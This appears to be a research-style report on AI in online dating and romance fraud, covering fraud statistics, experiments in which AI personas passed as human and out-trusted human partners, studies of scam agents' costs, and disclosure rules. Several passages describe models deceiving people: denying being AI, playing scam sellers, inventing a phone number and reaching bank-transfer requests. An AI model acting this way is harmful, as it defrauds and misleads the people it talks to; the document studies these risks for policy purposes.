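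Surveys suggest that the practice is growing fast, but they show much less clearly how common it is. Scientific American reported a 333 per cent rise in a year in singles who said they used AI to enhance their dating. That is a little over four times as many people, but they could still be a minority. The magazine also cited a 2025 Norton study in which six in ten dating-app users believed they had come across at least one conversation written by AI. This measures suspicion, and one odd chat in several years is enough for a user to answer yes. CBS News's *How people are using AI to spice up dating app profiles* attributes to Attraction Truth the figure that 20 per cent of single men aged 25 to 35 use AI to improve their profiles. Attraction Truth is an AI dating tool, so it benefits if the habit looks normal.

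Daters also use AI to alter or generate photos. Marissa, a 31-year-old in Boston, told CBS News that she increasingly looks for AI-free photos (*In the cutthroat world of online dating, men use AI*, October 2026). Most of the edits she notices are small, such as removing a bystander, which people could already do with Photoshop. Other photos look entirely generated, such as one on Bumble of a man tiling a bathroom wall in a suit. One man described his own AI-enhanced photos to CBS News as "very subtle". Fike (2026) also mentions fake holiday photos in *'Chatfishing' Is Becoming a Thing on Dating Apps*. "Chatfishing" is a play on "catfishing", the older word for courting someone under a false identity.

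The apps supply some of this help themselves. Tinder has used AI to help people pick their best photos, and in late 2024 Hinge's chief executive announced plans for a dating coach, according to Slashdot. *No more swiping?* (South China Morning Post, 2026) reports that many apps are losing users and hope AI will make better matches. At an event held by Known, a new app, guests received an envelope revealing whom the AI matchmaker had chosen for them. This kind of matchmaker affects who meets whom, but it doesn't talk for the guests.

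In 2023 the dating app Snack let users train an avatar to chat on their behalf. A Los Angeles Times reporter (2023) chatted with the avatar of a man called Jackson, which described a great first date and then proposed dinner or drinks. Jackson could read the exchange afterwards and decide whether to write himself. In *Are AI clones the future of dating?*, Tan describes training clones of himself on several small apps and spending $45 on AI-generated photos for one of them, Ice. His clone could chat with real users on Ice, and the app let people see whether they were talking to a bot. An app that hosts clones can label them, but if a dater connects a private assistant to an ordinary account, the match sees no label and the company running the app may not know about the assistant.

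### Deception or ordinary self-presentation

The usual defence is that dating profiles were never strictly factual. *Five ways artificial intelligence can improve your dating life*, in The Conversation, calls AI an "equalizer" because some people write charming descriptions easily or have friends who are talented photographers, and AI gives everyone else similar help for free. This is a good argument about profiles, which most readers know are a kind of advertisement. It also works for people writing in a second language, who may otherwise come across as duller than they are.

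Messages are a harder case, because people read them to find out what someone is like. A woman who enjoys a match's jokes will expect him to be funny at dinner, but if a chatbot wrote them, she hasn't learned whether he is. Scientific American reports that many daters meet people who were engaging by text and boring in person. If anyone can use AI to write witty messages, wit no longer helps daters judge a match, so AI may level the field partly by making it harder for anyone to choose well. It isn't clear that the users benefit either, since the magazine found no studies on whether people who let chatbots write their messages get more dates.

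ABC News' *AI chatbots hit the dating scene, becoming the lovelorn's modern-day Cyrano* (2026), the broadcaster's version of the Associated Press story, compares chatbots to the hero of the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*. Cyrano writes love letters for a handsome friend, and Roxane falls in love with the letters' writer, believing he is the friend. The comparison is less flattering to chatbot users than it may sound, because it puts them in the friend's role.

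The test the FTC's rule applies to companies, whether the other person would have acted differently had they known, resolves much of the disagreement. Hardly anyone would cancel a date over a tidied-up biography or a bystander removed from a beach photo. Many people would reconsider if they learned that the body in the photo was generated, or that a chatbot had written three weeks of late-night messages. Under this test, the amount of AI matters less than whether the match is relying on what the AI replaced. An assistant that chats unattended fails most clearly, because a match who writes about a parent's illness assumes that a person is reading.

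It is uncertain how much daters mind undisclosed AI, partly because surveys tend to ask about other things. In a Norton report from January 2026, which Tait cites, 67 per cent of online daters worldwide said they were open to dating an AI chatbot. That answer commits them to nothing, and the question was about a chatbot they knew to be one, so many of them might still resent a hidden one. Boston University's *Plenty of skepticism of AI in dating apps, especially among women* describes a survey by Kathryn Coduto, a media researcher, in which only 10 per cent of women and 20 per cent of men agreed that AI-powered dating apps lead to more successful relationships. That question was about results, and someone could be sceptical of them without thinking that an AI-written message is a lie.

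The harm in Case D also has a limit that Case C lacks. A dater who wants a relationship eventually has to show up in person, and his match can then compare him with his messages. She may lose a few weeks and an evening. The studio's customers had no such check, because most of their matches could never meet them, and they spent more coins each time a meeting was postponed.

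## How common it is, and why no one has a rate

Nobody has measured how much romance fraud involves a language model, or how many dating profiles are run by software. Governments and banks publish figures for romance fraud as a whole, and nearly all of these figures have risen steeply. But they are based on what victims report, and a victim who believes a human wrote the messages won't report that AI was involved.

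### Complaints and losses

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), a website for reporting online crime, received 23,159 complaints of "confidence/romance" fraud in 2025, with losses of $929 million, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps* reports that losses rose 38 per cent in a year. People over 60 lost $584 million of the 2025 total. The category covers any fraud in which the victim believes in a family, friendly or romantic relationship, so it includes the "grandparent" scam, in which a caller pretends to be a grandchild in trouble.

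The FTC (2026) received reports of $1.48 billion in romance scam losses for the same year, up 22 per cent. Its page says "million", evidently a misprint, since Global Dating Insights' *Romance Scams Outpace Other Fraud Types at $1.16 Billion* gives the FTC's total for the first nine months alone as $1.16 billion, from 55,604 reports. The FTC's figure of $2,020 "per person" must be a median, because the nine-month figures average nearly $21,000 a report. Half of the victims lose about $2,000 or less, and a minority lose so much that the average is about ten times the median.

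Adding the two American totals together would count many victims twice, because the FTC's database takes in reports from nearly 180 other sources, including IC3, according to the agency's congressional testimony, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). The FTC's figure for 2025 is also incomplete, because the agency collected no reports during that year's government shutdown.

British police received 10,784 reports of romance fraud in 2025, up 29 per cent, with losses of more than £102 million, according to the City of London Police's *Romance fraud costs UK victims £102 million as cases rise sharply*. The force thinks growing awareness and confidence in reporting may explain part of the rise. Its investigators have noticed more AI-generated images and messages but published no count.

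Reports of romance scams to Lloyds Banking Group rose 24 per cent in the year to the end of August, and reports from customers aged 18 to 24 rose 59 per cent, according to figures the bank released in September 2026 and cited in *Romance Fraud Targets Gen Z* (SmarterArticles, 2026). Lloyds apparently gave no case numbers by age, so the 59 per cent rise could mean 100 cases becoming 159 or 1,000 becoming 1,590. A year earlier, the bank highlighted a 52 per cent rise among customers over 55, according to The Independent's *The romance scam signs to look out for*.

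The average loss at Lloyds fell by 20 per cent to £4,078 while reports rose by 24 per cent, so total reported losses hardly changed (1.24 × 0.80 = 0.99). Many of the additional reports probably came from younger customers with less to lose. Reports could have risen because fraudsters are reaching more people, perhaps with AI's help, or because young customers have become more willing to tell their bank, but these percentages don't show which.

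Even two totals for the same country and year can be far apart. UK Finance, the banking trade body, put its members' romance fraud losses for 2025 at £39.2 million, well under half of the police figure. Some of the difference probably comes from money victims sent by other routes, and some from cases that banks classed as something else.

All these figures also lag behind the technology. The average romance fraud relationship reported to the bank TSB lasted 95 days, according to its *Money sent to romance scammers jumps 37 percent in a year* (2026). A victim who complained in early 2025 may therefore have met the fraudster in 2024 and chatted with a model that is now several generations old.

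### Romance-baiting under another name

The FBI gives each complaint exactly one crime type, so a woman who fell for an invented boyfriend and then lost her savings on his trading platform could appear under romance or investment, but not both. The FBI's description of cryptocurrency investment fraud closely matches romance-baiting, including the forced labour in Southeast Asia. The bureau counted 61,559 complaints of cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, with losses of $7.2 billion, nearly eight times the losses in the romance category.

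Some of those victims were never in a fake relationship and may instead have clicked on an advertisement or joined a chat group full of supposedly successful investors. The FBI doesn't publish separate figures for victims who were courted first. If just 13 per cent of the cryptocurrency investment losses followed a courtship, the romance-baiting losses filed under investment would equal all the losses filed under romance.

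The FTC has a similar difficulty classifying cases. Its *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026) describes romance scammers who casually offer investment advice and lead people to a fake platform, and investment scammers who pose as friendly advisers. The same chat can fit both descriptions. For scams that began on social media, people reported losing $1.1 billion to investment scams and $298 million to romance scams in 2025, but how a case is classified may depend on which part of the story the victim tells.

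### Victims who never complain

Most victims don't report. The FTC relies on a study in which only 4.8 per cent of people who had experienced mass-market consumer fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private American organisation that handles complaints about companies. The rate for romance fraud may be lower, because victims feel ashamed, or higher, because larger losses give them more reason to go to the police.

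The FTC has tried to correct for underreporting, but its estimates are very uncertain. People over 60 reported losing about $2.4 billion to fraud of all kinds in 2024. The agency estimated their actual losses at between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, depending on the method, according to Fox Business' *Older Americans lost up to $81.5B in the past year*.

Underreporting also distorts comparisons between the four cases. Victims in Cases A and B eventually discover that their money is gone. A customer in Case C who bought credits on a dating app may conclude that he was just unlucky, and people don't complain to the FBI when they learn that a match used ChatGPT to write messages. Complaint statistics therefore cover the compounds poorly, the fake dating apps hardly at all, and ordinary daters not at all.

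### The FBI's AI label

The FBI's 2025 report does include official figures on AI, labelling any complaint that referred to artificial intelligence as "AI Related". The label covered 626 romance complaints (2.7 per cent), with losses of $19 million, and 4,356 investment complaints (6 per cent), with losses of $632 million.

The 2.7 per cent figure is almost certainly much too low as a measure of hidden chatbots, because it depends on victims noticing or guessing that AI was used. The FBI thinks many victims of investment fraud also don't realise how far AI may be involved. But the AI label also covers cases with no chatbot, such as those involving cloned voices. The FBI puts losses from fake distress calls that use cloned voices at more than $5 million, apparently as part of the $19 million. The label also covers deepfake videos of celebrities and, by the FBI's definition, would cover a complaint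 about a worthless "AI trading" product, which may help to explain why the share is higher for investment fraud.

Scaling up the FBI's figure doesn't fix it. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimated that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online crime in 2025, about seven times what they reported to the FBI. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) adds that the group put AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. That is almost exactly seven times the $893 million in all the FBI's AI-labelled complaints, so the group seems to have used the same multiplier. This multiplier accounts for victims who didn't report their losses, but not for those who complained without knowing that AI was involved, who are probably the larger gap.

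### Five indirect measures

Interviews with compound insiders cover a different part of the fraud. All 34 said they used ChatGPT daily, but treating that as a rate would overstate AI use, since a worker who opens ChatGPT every day may still type most messages unaided. The interviews probably understate the use of personas that run unattended, because those leave no escaped workers to interview.

AI companies' reports on banned accounts, by contrast, document each case well, because the company can read what passed through its model, but together they give only a minimum count. A company can't see fraud groups that use a rival's model or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately. The number of published cases also depends on how many investigators a company employs and which cases it finds worth writing up. An unusual case of automation makes a more interesting report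 than a routine one, such as a worker translating flirtatious messages into Spanish, so the reports may make full automation look more typical than it is.

Complaint statistics miss much of this activity. The Chinese studio's AI personas chatted with at least 25,000 people in two weeks of April 2026, more than the number who filed romance complaints with the FBI in all of 2025.

Companies that trace cryptocurrency estimate scam proceeds by linking wallet addresses to known frauds and adding up the payments. This includes payments from victims who never complain, but misses wallets that nobody has linked to a fraud and money that never becomes cryptocurrency. In the FBI's figures, complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for 84 per cent of investment losses but only 42 per cent of romance losses, so tracing would miss most of the older kind of romance fraud. Tracing usually underestimates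 proceeds, though it can overestimate them if analysts count transfers between a syndicate's own wallets as new income. It can't directly show whether scammers used AI, because a payment looks the same whether a person or an AI wrote the messages before it.

Dating companies can count the fake accounts they remove, but this figure can overstate the number of frauds, because one group may open thousands of accounts and software may delete most of them before they send a message. The count also misses the accounts that matter most, the ones convincing enough to avoid detection. A company that improves its detection can report more removals even if the number of fakes on its app is falling. The company also may not know whether a removed account belonged to a person, a simple script or an AI persona.

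User surveys at least cover AI. Norton found that six in ten dating-app users had suspected a chat was written by AI, but false alarms alone could produce that figure. A stiff reply or an odd phrase might make a user suspect a human match. If users wrongly suspected one match in twenty, 64 per cent of them would have suspected at least one after twenty matches, even with no AI on the apps. The true number of encounters could also be higher than the survey suggests, because users can't report the chats that fooled them. Norton sells security software, so it has an interest in people worrying.

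### Graphika's change of view

Graphika is one of the few observers to have looked twice at generative AI in romance scams. Its analysts saw little of it in 2025 and more by the time le Roux wrote in March 2026. Because the same company made both observations, they are better evidence of a trend than two unrelated studies would be. But Graphika published no counts with them, so the rise could be from 1 per cent of schemes to 5 per cent, or from 10 per cent to 60 per cent.

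The finding of "little" AI in 2025 may be consistent with the insiders' accounts, because the two groups could see different things. Graphika investigates networks on social media, where it can see profiles, pictures and posts. Compound workers were describing private chats, and a message polished by ChatGPT carries no mark of it. Scammers could therefore have used AI heavily in the Line with very little of it visible in public.

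For the same reason, the later rise is better evidence about pictures and profiles than about who writes the chats. Even for pictures the evidence is uncertain, because the synthetic ones that analysts recognise are the less convincing ones. As image models improve, the number analysts spot could level off or fall while use keeps growing.

### A worked range

Working roughly from the published figures, reasonable people could reach very different estimates of how many Americans fell victim in 2025 to a romance fraud, including romance-baiting, in which a language model wrote at least some of the messages.

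The calculation starts with the FBI's 23,159 romance complaints and counts each as one victim. It then adds a share of the 61,559 cryptocurrency investment complaints, since some of those frauds began with a courtship. No one has published that share, so the figures used, 10 per cent in the low case and 60 per cent in the high case, are guesses. To account for victims who did not report, the low case multiplies the total by 4, roughly the ratio of the FTC's lowest estimate of older people's losses to the losses they reported. The high case multiplies it by 21, based on the finding that 4.8 per cent of victims complain. The low case uses the FBI's 2.7 per cent as the share of victims who received AI-generated messages. The high case uses 90 per cent, which assumes that fraudsters everywhere work much as the 34 insiders did. Both cases assume that unreported frauds used AI as often as reported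 ones.

| Step | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency investment complaints that began with a courtship | 10% | 60% |
| Resulting number of romance fraud complaints | 29,315 | 60,094 |
| Victims for each complaint | 4 | 21 |
| Share who received messages a model wrote | 2.7% | 90% |
| Victims who received them | about 3,200 | about 1.1 million |

The high estimate is about 360 times the low one. How complaints are filed accounts for a factor of two in that gap, and underreporting accounts for a factor of five. The remaining factor of 33 comes from the share of chats that involve AI, the only input that no agency records.

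Neither end of the range is very believable. The low case assumes that every victim who didn't mention AI was chatting with someone who wrote without it, which is hard to accept given the interviews. It also leaves out nearly everyone in Case C, since people who lose small sums on credits rarely complain to the FBI. The high case assumes that every romance fraudster works the way some Southeast Asian compounds do, and it applies a reporting rate that comes largely from smaller frauds. The true figure is probably well inside the range, but the published data aren't enough to locate it.

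For AI personas that chat without a person approving their messages, the low end would be close to zero, because no insider described a compound that had automated the whole Line. The high end would be a guess, not based on any published figure.

### Data that would give a rate

The filing problem is the easiest to fix. Agencies could let a complaint list two crime types and ask every victim of investment fraud whether it began with a romance or friendship. Measuring underreporting requires a survey of the general population that asks about both reported and unreported fraud. The survey would have to be large, because if one adult in 300 fell victim in a year, 30,000 interviews would find only about 100 victims.

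To learn who wrote the messages, researchers could ask a random sample of victims for their chat histories, and AI developers could search their records for the same text. About 400 chats would be enough to estimate a share to within five percentage points. A match would be strong evidence of AI use, and the developer could also see whether the request came from someone using an ordinary chatbot account or from software running unattended, which would help separate Case A from Case B. Finding no match would prove little, since the fraudster might have edited the draft, used an open-weight model or written the message himself. The result would therefore be a minimum, though a much better one than 2.7 per cent.

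Police could supply some of the missing data. Computers from a raided compound may hold both the drafts and the messages workers sent, so investigators could count how often the two match. But raided sites may not be typical, and more automated operations are probably harder to raid.

None of this would cover Case D, which produces neither complaints nor seized computers. The best source for that case is the daters who use the tools. A survey could ask a random sample of them whether they had sent a match an AI-written message in the past month, and whether any assistant had sent a reply without their reading it first. Some would deny it out of embarrassment, but they would know the answer, unlike people asked whether they have ever met a bot.

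## Whether an AI can pass as human, win trust and do it cheaply

Fraudsters will hand more of the courtship to language models only if the models can pass as people, win strangers' trust and cost less than the people now doing the work. Researchers have tested each of these conditions in experiments, but never together and never on real victims. A week-long trial by Gressel and colleagues comes closest to testing the Line, the slow trust-building stage.

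### A week with two partners

The researchers recruited 36 volunteers from the first author's university and networks connected with it. Four took part in a pilot and 32 enrolled in the main study, but 10 of those withdrew for lack of time or interest. The 22 who finished were 14 women and 8 men from 12 countries. They understood that the study was about how people form relationships online, and that they would text two partners over WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes each per day for seven days. They believed both partners were people, but one was the AI persona with the daily agenda and the deliberate typos.

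The other partner was a person recruited at the same university, who had six hours of training and then chatted with the participant as part of normal work duties. Both partners followed seven-day agendas based on fraudsters' playbooks and victims' chats, and kept the conversation platonic. On the last day, each asked the participant to install a harmless app that stood in for the fake trading platform.

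Before anyone mentioned AI, the participants rated how much they trusted each partner. Averaged over all the scales, they trusted the AI more (p = 0.007). If people trusted the two equally, chance would produce a gap at least that large about seven times in a thousand. The p-value doesn't measure the size of the gap.

The AI's lead was clearest on emotional trust, meaning how freely participants felt they could talk and confide (p = 0.004). Participants also felt more connected to the AI (p = 0.020). Its lead on reliableness, which covers keeping promises and turning up when expected, was weaker and may have been due to chance (p = 0.076). This slightly weakens the parallel with fraud, because someone putting savings on a friend's trading platform has to believe the friend is reliable as well as easy to confide in.

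Ten of the 22 participants (46 per cent) installed the app the AI suggested, and four (18 per cent) installed the one the human suggested. Participants sent 70 to 80 per cent of their messages to the AI, and one called the AI's company "almost addictive".

The AI made glaring mistakes, such as forgetting a participant's name or introducing itself twice, but participants accepted its apologies for being forgetful. Some had moments of doubt, usually because it seemed to know so much. One asked their chat partner whether he was using AI to answer, and believed him when he said he was typing between work projects. This participant wrote afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

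When the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was an AI and asked which, 20 of the 22 participants chose correctly, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, in which people who know the answer reinterpret oddities they had earlier explained away. The participants may also have noticed the differences all along but had no reason to ask what caused them. The AI's kindness may even have given it away as well as winning their trust, since the participant who asked about AI had become suspicious because the answers were so nice and caring. Choosing between two partners is also easier than judging one. The participants could compare the AI with a human and knew that one of the two was an AI, while a dater who wonders about a match has neither advantage.

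### How much of the gap belongs to the AI

The most obvious problem with the comparison is that the human staff may not have performed like real fraudsters. Gressel and colleagues point out that their staff lacked a real fraudster's months of practice and the desperation that forced labour creates, so a real syndicate might do better. But compound workers with a hundred open chats have only minutes for each, and many are newcomers reading from scripts. It's hard to say whether the trained staff were better or worse than the people a model would replace.

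The requests also differed. The human recommended a puzzle app, while the AI recommended a productivity app that its character claimed to have helped improve and had been mentioning since day five. Trying the productivity app was a favour to a friend, so participants might have agreed to it more readily whether a human or an AI asked. Swapping the apps between the partners for half the participants would have shown how much this mattered.

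The numbers are also small. Gressel and colleagues call the difference in installations significant, but every participant received both requests, so its significance depends on how many people installed both apps. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, then six people installed only the AI's app and nobody installed only the human's, a split that chance would produce about 3 times in 100. If no one installed both, then ten people installed only the AI's app and four only the human's, which chance would produce about 18 times in 100. The trust ratings are firmer evidence than the installations.

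The researchers argue that their university sample makes the result more worrying, since these people were probably more at ease with technology than typical targets. That is plausible, but the setting would also have raised trust in both partners. Both had introduced themselves as part of the study team, so the participants had good reason to think they were safe and their requests harmless. A stranger who sends a "wrong number" text has no such introduction. Because the setting would have raised trust in both partners, it casts more doubt on the 46 per cent than on the gap between them.

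The daily minimum matters for the same reason. Real targets can stop replying at any time, and many do so in the first few exchanges. The experiment could not test this stage because participants had agreed to keep chatting. Nearly a third of those who enrolled left anyway, and those who stayed may have been the ones who enjoyed the chats.

Installing a free app also costs nothing, so the 46 per cent figure doesn't predict how many people would hand over money. The experiment does show that a commercial model could keep up a character for a week, and that nearly everyone who doubted it went back to believing in it.

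### Telling an AI from a person in text

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) tested whether people can spot an AI when they are trying to. They used the three-way game that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge chats by text with a person and a machine at the same time and then decides which is the person. The 284 participants, a mix of undergraduates and people recruited online, played 1,023 games of up to five minutes.

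Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the actual human in 73 per cent of games when it was instructed to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Meta's open-weight LLaMa-3.1 won 56 per cent with the same character, about as often as its human rivals. Without the character, GPT-4.5 won 36 per cent and LLaMa-3.1 won 38 per cent. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s included as a check on the judges, won 23 per cent.

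The judges mostly made small talk, asking about the other side's day or job, and half the games included questions about feelings, opinions or experiences. People discuss the same topics on dating apps. Questions about human experiences and the weather were among the least useful for identifying the machine. Judges did best when they wrote something bizarre to see how the other side would react, or told it to ignore its instructions, but few tried either. On a dating app, these tactics could put off a real person.

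People did somewhat better against earlier models. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) describes a public guessing game from that year in which players chatting with a bot recognised it 60 per cent of the time.

Working with an AI doesn't seem to help people recognise it much either. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), participants collaborated by live text in groups of three that could include one or two AIs, then labelled each teammate as human, AI or "not sure". Leaving out the "not sure" answers, they labelled the AIs human about 62 per cent of the time (358 times, against 217 labelled AI) and the actual humans about 67 per cent of the time. Their sensitivity score, d′, was 0.117, where zero means guessing, and the margin of error includes zero. Participants rated the AIs slightly lower for humanness (5.10 against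 5.40), so they noticed some difference, but not enough to tell which teammates were AIs.

AI is still worse at passing as human in speech than in text. *Human or Machine?* (2026) found that none of the speech-to-speech systems it tested passed, while listeners recognised recordings of two people talking as human up to 87 per cent of the time in English and 70 per cent in Chinese. Experience with AI mattered more than age or other personal traits, so the researchers expect passing to become harder as the public gets used to these systems. A phone call is therefore a better check than more texting, but it can't rule out a scam-compound worker who uses a model to write the messages, because that worker can answer the phone.

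### Five minutes and several weeks

In one important way, a short Turing test is harder for an AI than a dating chat, because the judge knows that one of two chat partners is a machine and only has to find it. People on a dating app are mostly wondering whether they like the other person, and a false accusation could end things with someone real. The 22 volunteers in the WhatsApp study behaved like daters until the researchers told them about the AI, and then almost immediately became good at spotting it.

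Short tests are easier for the AI because they leave little time for mistakes. The typical game in Jones and Bergen's study had eight messages and lasted 4.2 minutes. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) states more generally that AI text is hardest to recognise in short exchanges. Over weeks, an AI has to remember details such as a sister's name and what it said it did last Sunday, and keep explaining why it can't meet.

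If an AI had a 2 per cent chance each day of making a mistake that exposed it, about 13 per cent of targets would have found out after a week, and about 70 per cent after two months. Going undetected for a week is therefore weak evidence that an AI could last through a two-month courtship, if later mistakes are as damaging as early ones. They may be less damaging, because participants in the experiment had come to like the AI by the end of the week and forgave lapses that would have looked damning in a first message. Real victims may forgive even more, since admitting the truth would mean losing both the relationship and any money already sent.

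No published experiment has established which effect is stronger over a month or more. The best evidence comes from fraudsters, one of whom courted the AI called Jason for twelve days before asking it to install a trading app. But a fraudster who expects to be paid soon is unlikely to ask hard questions, and researchers were supervising Jason's replies.

### The price of a conversation

In *Cheap Date?*, Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026) set out to compare the cost of AI agents with that of workers in scam centres. They built a simulated dating site, social network and webmail service, and had models try to carry out a romance scam from first contact to an email asking for a bank transfer. According to EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026), the researchers gave 19 models ten attempts each, and 21 of the 190 runs reached the payment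 request, all by open-weight models. Since each model had only ten attempts, at least three models must have reached that stage.

The successful runs cost about $0.20 on average. Francis and colleagues conclude that capable open-weight models could cut a scammer's operating costs by more than 90 per cent.

The 20-cent figure leaves out the failures. The average across all 190 runs was about 30 cents, for a total of about $57, or $2.71 for each payment request. A syndicate would soon drop the models that didn't work, so its cost per run would probably be closer to 20 cents. Neither figure includes accounts, phone numbers or staff to fix things when a platform bans the profile. Compounds were paying $70 to $100 for a fake profile, several hundred times the cost of a run, though one profile can be used on many targets before it is lost.

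More importantly, Francis and colleagues programmed the simulated targets to comply so they could observe the agents through the whole sequence. The 20 cents therefore covers getting as far as asking for money when the target never doubts, hesitates or stops replying. It doesn't show what obtaining a payment would cost. The researchers list longer interactions, less compliant targets and account bans as things to test next.

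*I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) did vary the targets, but in a much simpler fraud. Ten models played a seller who was giving away patio furniture and wanted a $70 delivery fee in advance. The same models played the buyers, who paid in 737 of 1,200 chats. Running both sides cost about 2.5 cents per payment. When the model playing the seller went along with the scam, three types of buyer, including one who disliked paying in advance, paid in 87 to 92 per cent of chats. Guarded buyers, who wanted evidence that the seller was a person they could find again, paid in only 21 per cent.

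Some of the models got past even these buyers. Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model, gave 16 of them an invented phone number, and all 16 paid. The buyers couldn't call it, as real people often do. For these suspicious buyers, the cost was only about 9 cents per payment, based on Squire's average of 1.5 cents a chat and 50 payments from 300 chats. We can infer little about courtship from a furniture sale that usually closes by the third exchange, but the cost could rise a great deal and still be small next to the thousands of dollars a fraudster expects.

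These two experiments seem to disagree about the big commercial models. Francis and colleagues found the safeguards of frontier models robust, and no closed model reached the payment request. In Squire's test, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet took money from most of the less suspicious buyers. The difference is probably that the fraud was more obvious in the first experiment. An invented lover who emails a stranger to ask for a bank transfer looks like a scam from the request alone, while a delivery fee for garden chairs could be genuine. Courtship looks even more innocent, and the WhatsApp experiment and the Chinese studio's dating apps both showed this using Claude. A syndicate that uses its own people for the Sinker would not need a model for the stage it is most likely to refuse.

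The best cost figure for chats that last weeks comes from Spokoyny and colleagues, who used AI characters to keep real fraudsters talking. Because the software resends instructions and history with every request, at the busiest times their model read about 90 units of text for each one it wrote. At list prices, that peak usage would have cost a little over $15 a day, nearly all of it for reading. Providers charge much less for text they have recently processed, and the actual bill for the whole system averaged $72.61 a month, or about $2 per character if all 37 were in use.

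### Why captives can still look cheaper

A 90 per cent saving is hard to reconcile with the insiders' statement that trafficked labour was cheaper than a model, but both could be true.

Timing is part of the answer. The insiders spoke in 2025 at the latest, and the simulated dating site dates from December 2026, after prices had fallen and open-weight models had improved. The insiders were also comparing captives with the models they were allowed to use. Their managers had banned Chinese models, which ruled out some cheap and capable ones, including Kimi, the model Spokoyny and colleagues used to get their $72.61 figure. A Chinese open-weight model can run on a server outside China without sending any data there, but the managers may not have known or trusted that.

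The cost of using captive workers also depends on whether a group already runs a compound. An existing compound has paid for its walls, guards and dormitories, so an extra hour of chat from someone locked inside costs it almost nothing, while a model costs something for every message. The compound therefore has little to gain from replacing the workers it holds. A group starting from scratch would need a building, recruiters and protection from the police before it could get chat that cheaply, so a model is clearly cheaper for a new group.

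Romance scams often use human workers and AI together. Kinetz (2026), in *Four days to make victims fall in love*, reports that the trafficked worker who posed as Ella used software built with AI models, and that his targets included a widowed tailor in Kurdistan, a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan and a port officer in Argentina. If such a worker costs a compound $20 a day, which is only a guess, each of his hundred or so chats costs it 20 cents a day in labour. At that rate, AI has already cut the labour cost of each chat so far that replacing him would save little.

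These costs are small compared with what victims lose. If a fraud group courts 1,000 people and ten of them lose $2,000 each, roughly the median loss reported to the FTC, it makes $20,000. Automation that saved a dollar per target would save the group $1,000, but if the AI were slightly less convincing and lost it one victim, the group would be $1,000 worse off overall. If the AI were slightly more convincing, an eleventh victim would bring in another $2,000, twice the saving on labour.

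## What a disclosure rule must do to protect anyone

The bot-disclosure laws in California and the European Union require someone to correct the mistaken belief that a person is writing. Whether this protects anyone depends partly on what counts as disclosure and who must provide it.

### Four forms of disclosure

Disclosure here means telling a person, in a way they are likely to notice and understand, that software is writing the messages they receive. It does not tell them what the sender wants. A rule can require disclosure in four forms.

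A notice at the start is a message such as "You are chatting with an AI", sent with or before the first reply. The recipient does not have to do anything to receive it, but it does not carry over when the chat moves from a dating app to WhatsApp.

A model self-discloses when it truthfully answers someone who asks whether it is human. This helps only people who ask, and a dater who asks may insult a real person. In the week-long WhatsApp trial, the participant who asked believed the denial.

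A visible label is a badge on the profile or beside the messages that stays there for the whole chat. Its design matters a great deal, because hardly anyone could have understood the label JDI Dating used, a "v" inside a "C".

A machine-readable mark is a signal that software can detect. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds for images: signed metadata, which records the tool that made a picture but is lost in a screenshot, and watermarks hidden in the pixels. A chat message has no pixels and usually no file to hold metadata, so the mark would have to be in the choice of words, and rewording the message can destroy it. Even a mark that survives helps the recipient only if an app reads it and shows a label.

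Economists and biologists who study signals ask how hard they are to fake. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) classes self-declared AI labels as conventional signals, which are reliable only as long as other people punish misuse. Handicap signals, by contrast, can be so burdensome to fake that the deception isn't worthwhile. A fraudster in a dating chat can send a false signal by omitting the AI label, which takes no effort.

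Provable marks are therefore more attractive than declarations, though not for everyone. *The Limits of Verifiability* (Lizzeri, Lou and Perego, 2026) compares claims tied to evidence with claims that are not. In their model, tying claims to evidence improves communication when the two sides' interests are far apart and hinders it when they are close. A fraud group's interests are almost completely opposed to its target's. A dater who writes in Portuguese and has a model translate has interests much closer to his match's, and his own explanation would tell her more than a mark that made him look like a bot.

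### Three parties who could owe it

The person or company running the bot knows whether software sends the messages unattended and what the chat is for, but also has the most to lose by disclosing either.

The company that built the model can train it to admit to being an AI, which would affect every operator who uses the model. But the company sees only what operators send, and the Chinese studio's requests looked like those of an honest companion app. Models also don't reliably refuse dishonest roles by default. When Squire asked ten off-the-shelf models to play the seller in the delivery-fee scam, using an ordinary instruction and no trick to get around safeguards, eight played the role in almost every chat. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also retrain it to deny being an AI.

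The platform that hosts the chat can label an account without its operator's consent, and it can detect patterns that no single user can see, such as one device running fifty profiles. But it can't see who wrote a message that someone pasted in. According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, most social media platforms rely on users to declare realistic synthetic content. The platforms usually label what their own tools produce automatically, and several have adopted signed metadata to identify other AI content, but neither method helps much with a chat message written elsewhere. A dating app that relied on users' declarations would depend on fraudsters to disclose their own use of AI. There is a case for expecting more of platforms, because their own features help fraudsters win trust. *“It Felt Real” Victim Perspectives on Platform Design and Longer-Running Scams* (Xiao, Xiao and Shen, 2025)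 lists several features that scammers use, including professional-looking profile verification, recommendations that reinforce contact, and private chat.

In Case C, the company that owns the dating app is both operator and platform, so a duty on the platform adds no independent check. The nearest outside parties are the app's distributor and its payment processor.

### The argument in five premises

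The case for a disclosure rule can be set out as five premises:

1. The rule covers what the operator is doing.
2. The law can reach someone who owes the duty.
3. Investigators can find breaches.
4. The notice reaches the person before the harm does.
5. A person who knows acts differently.

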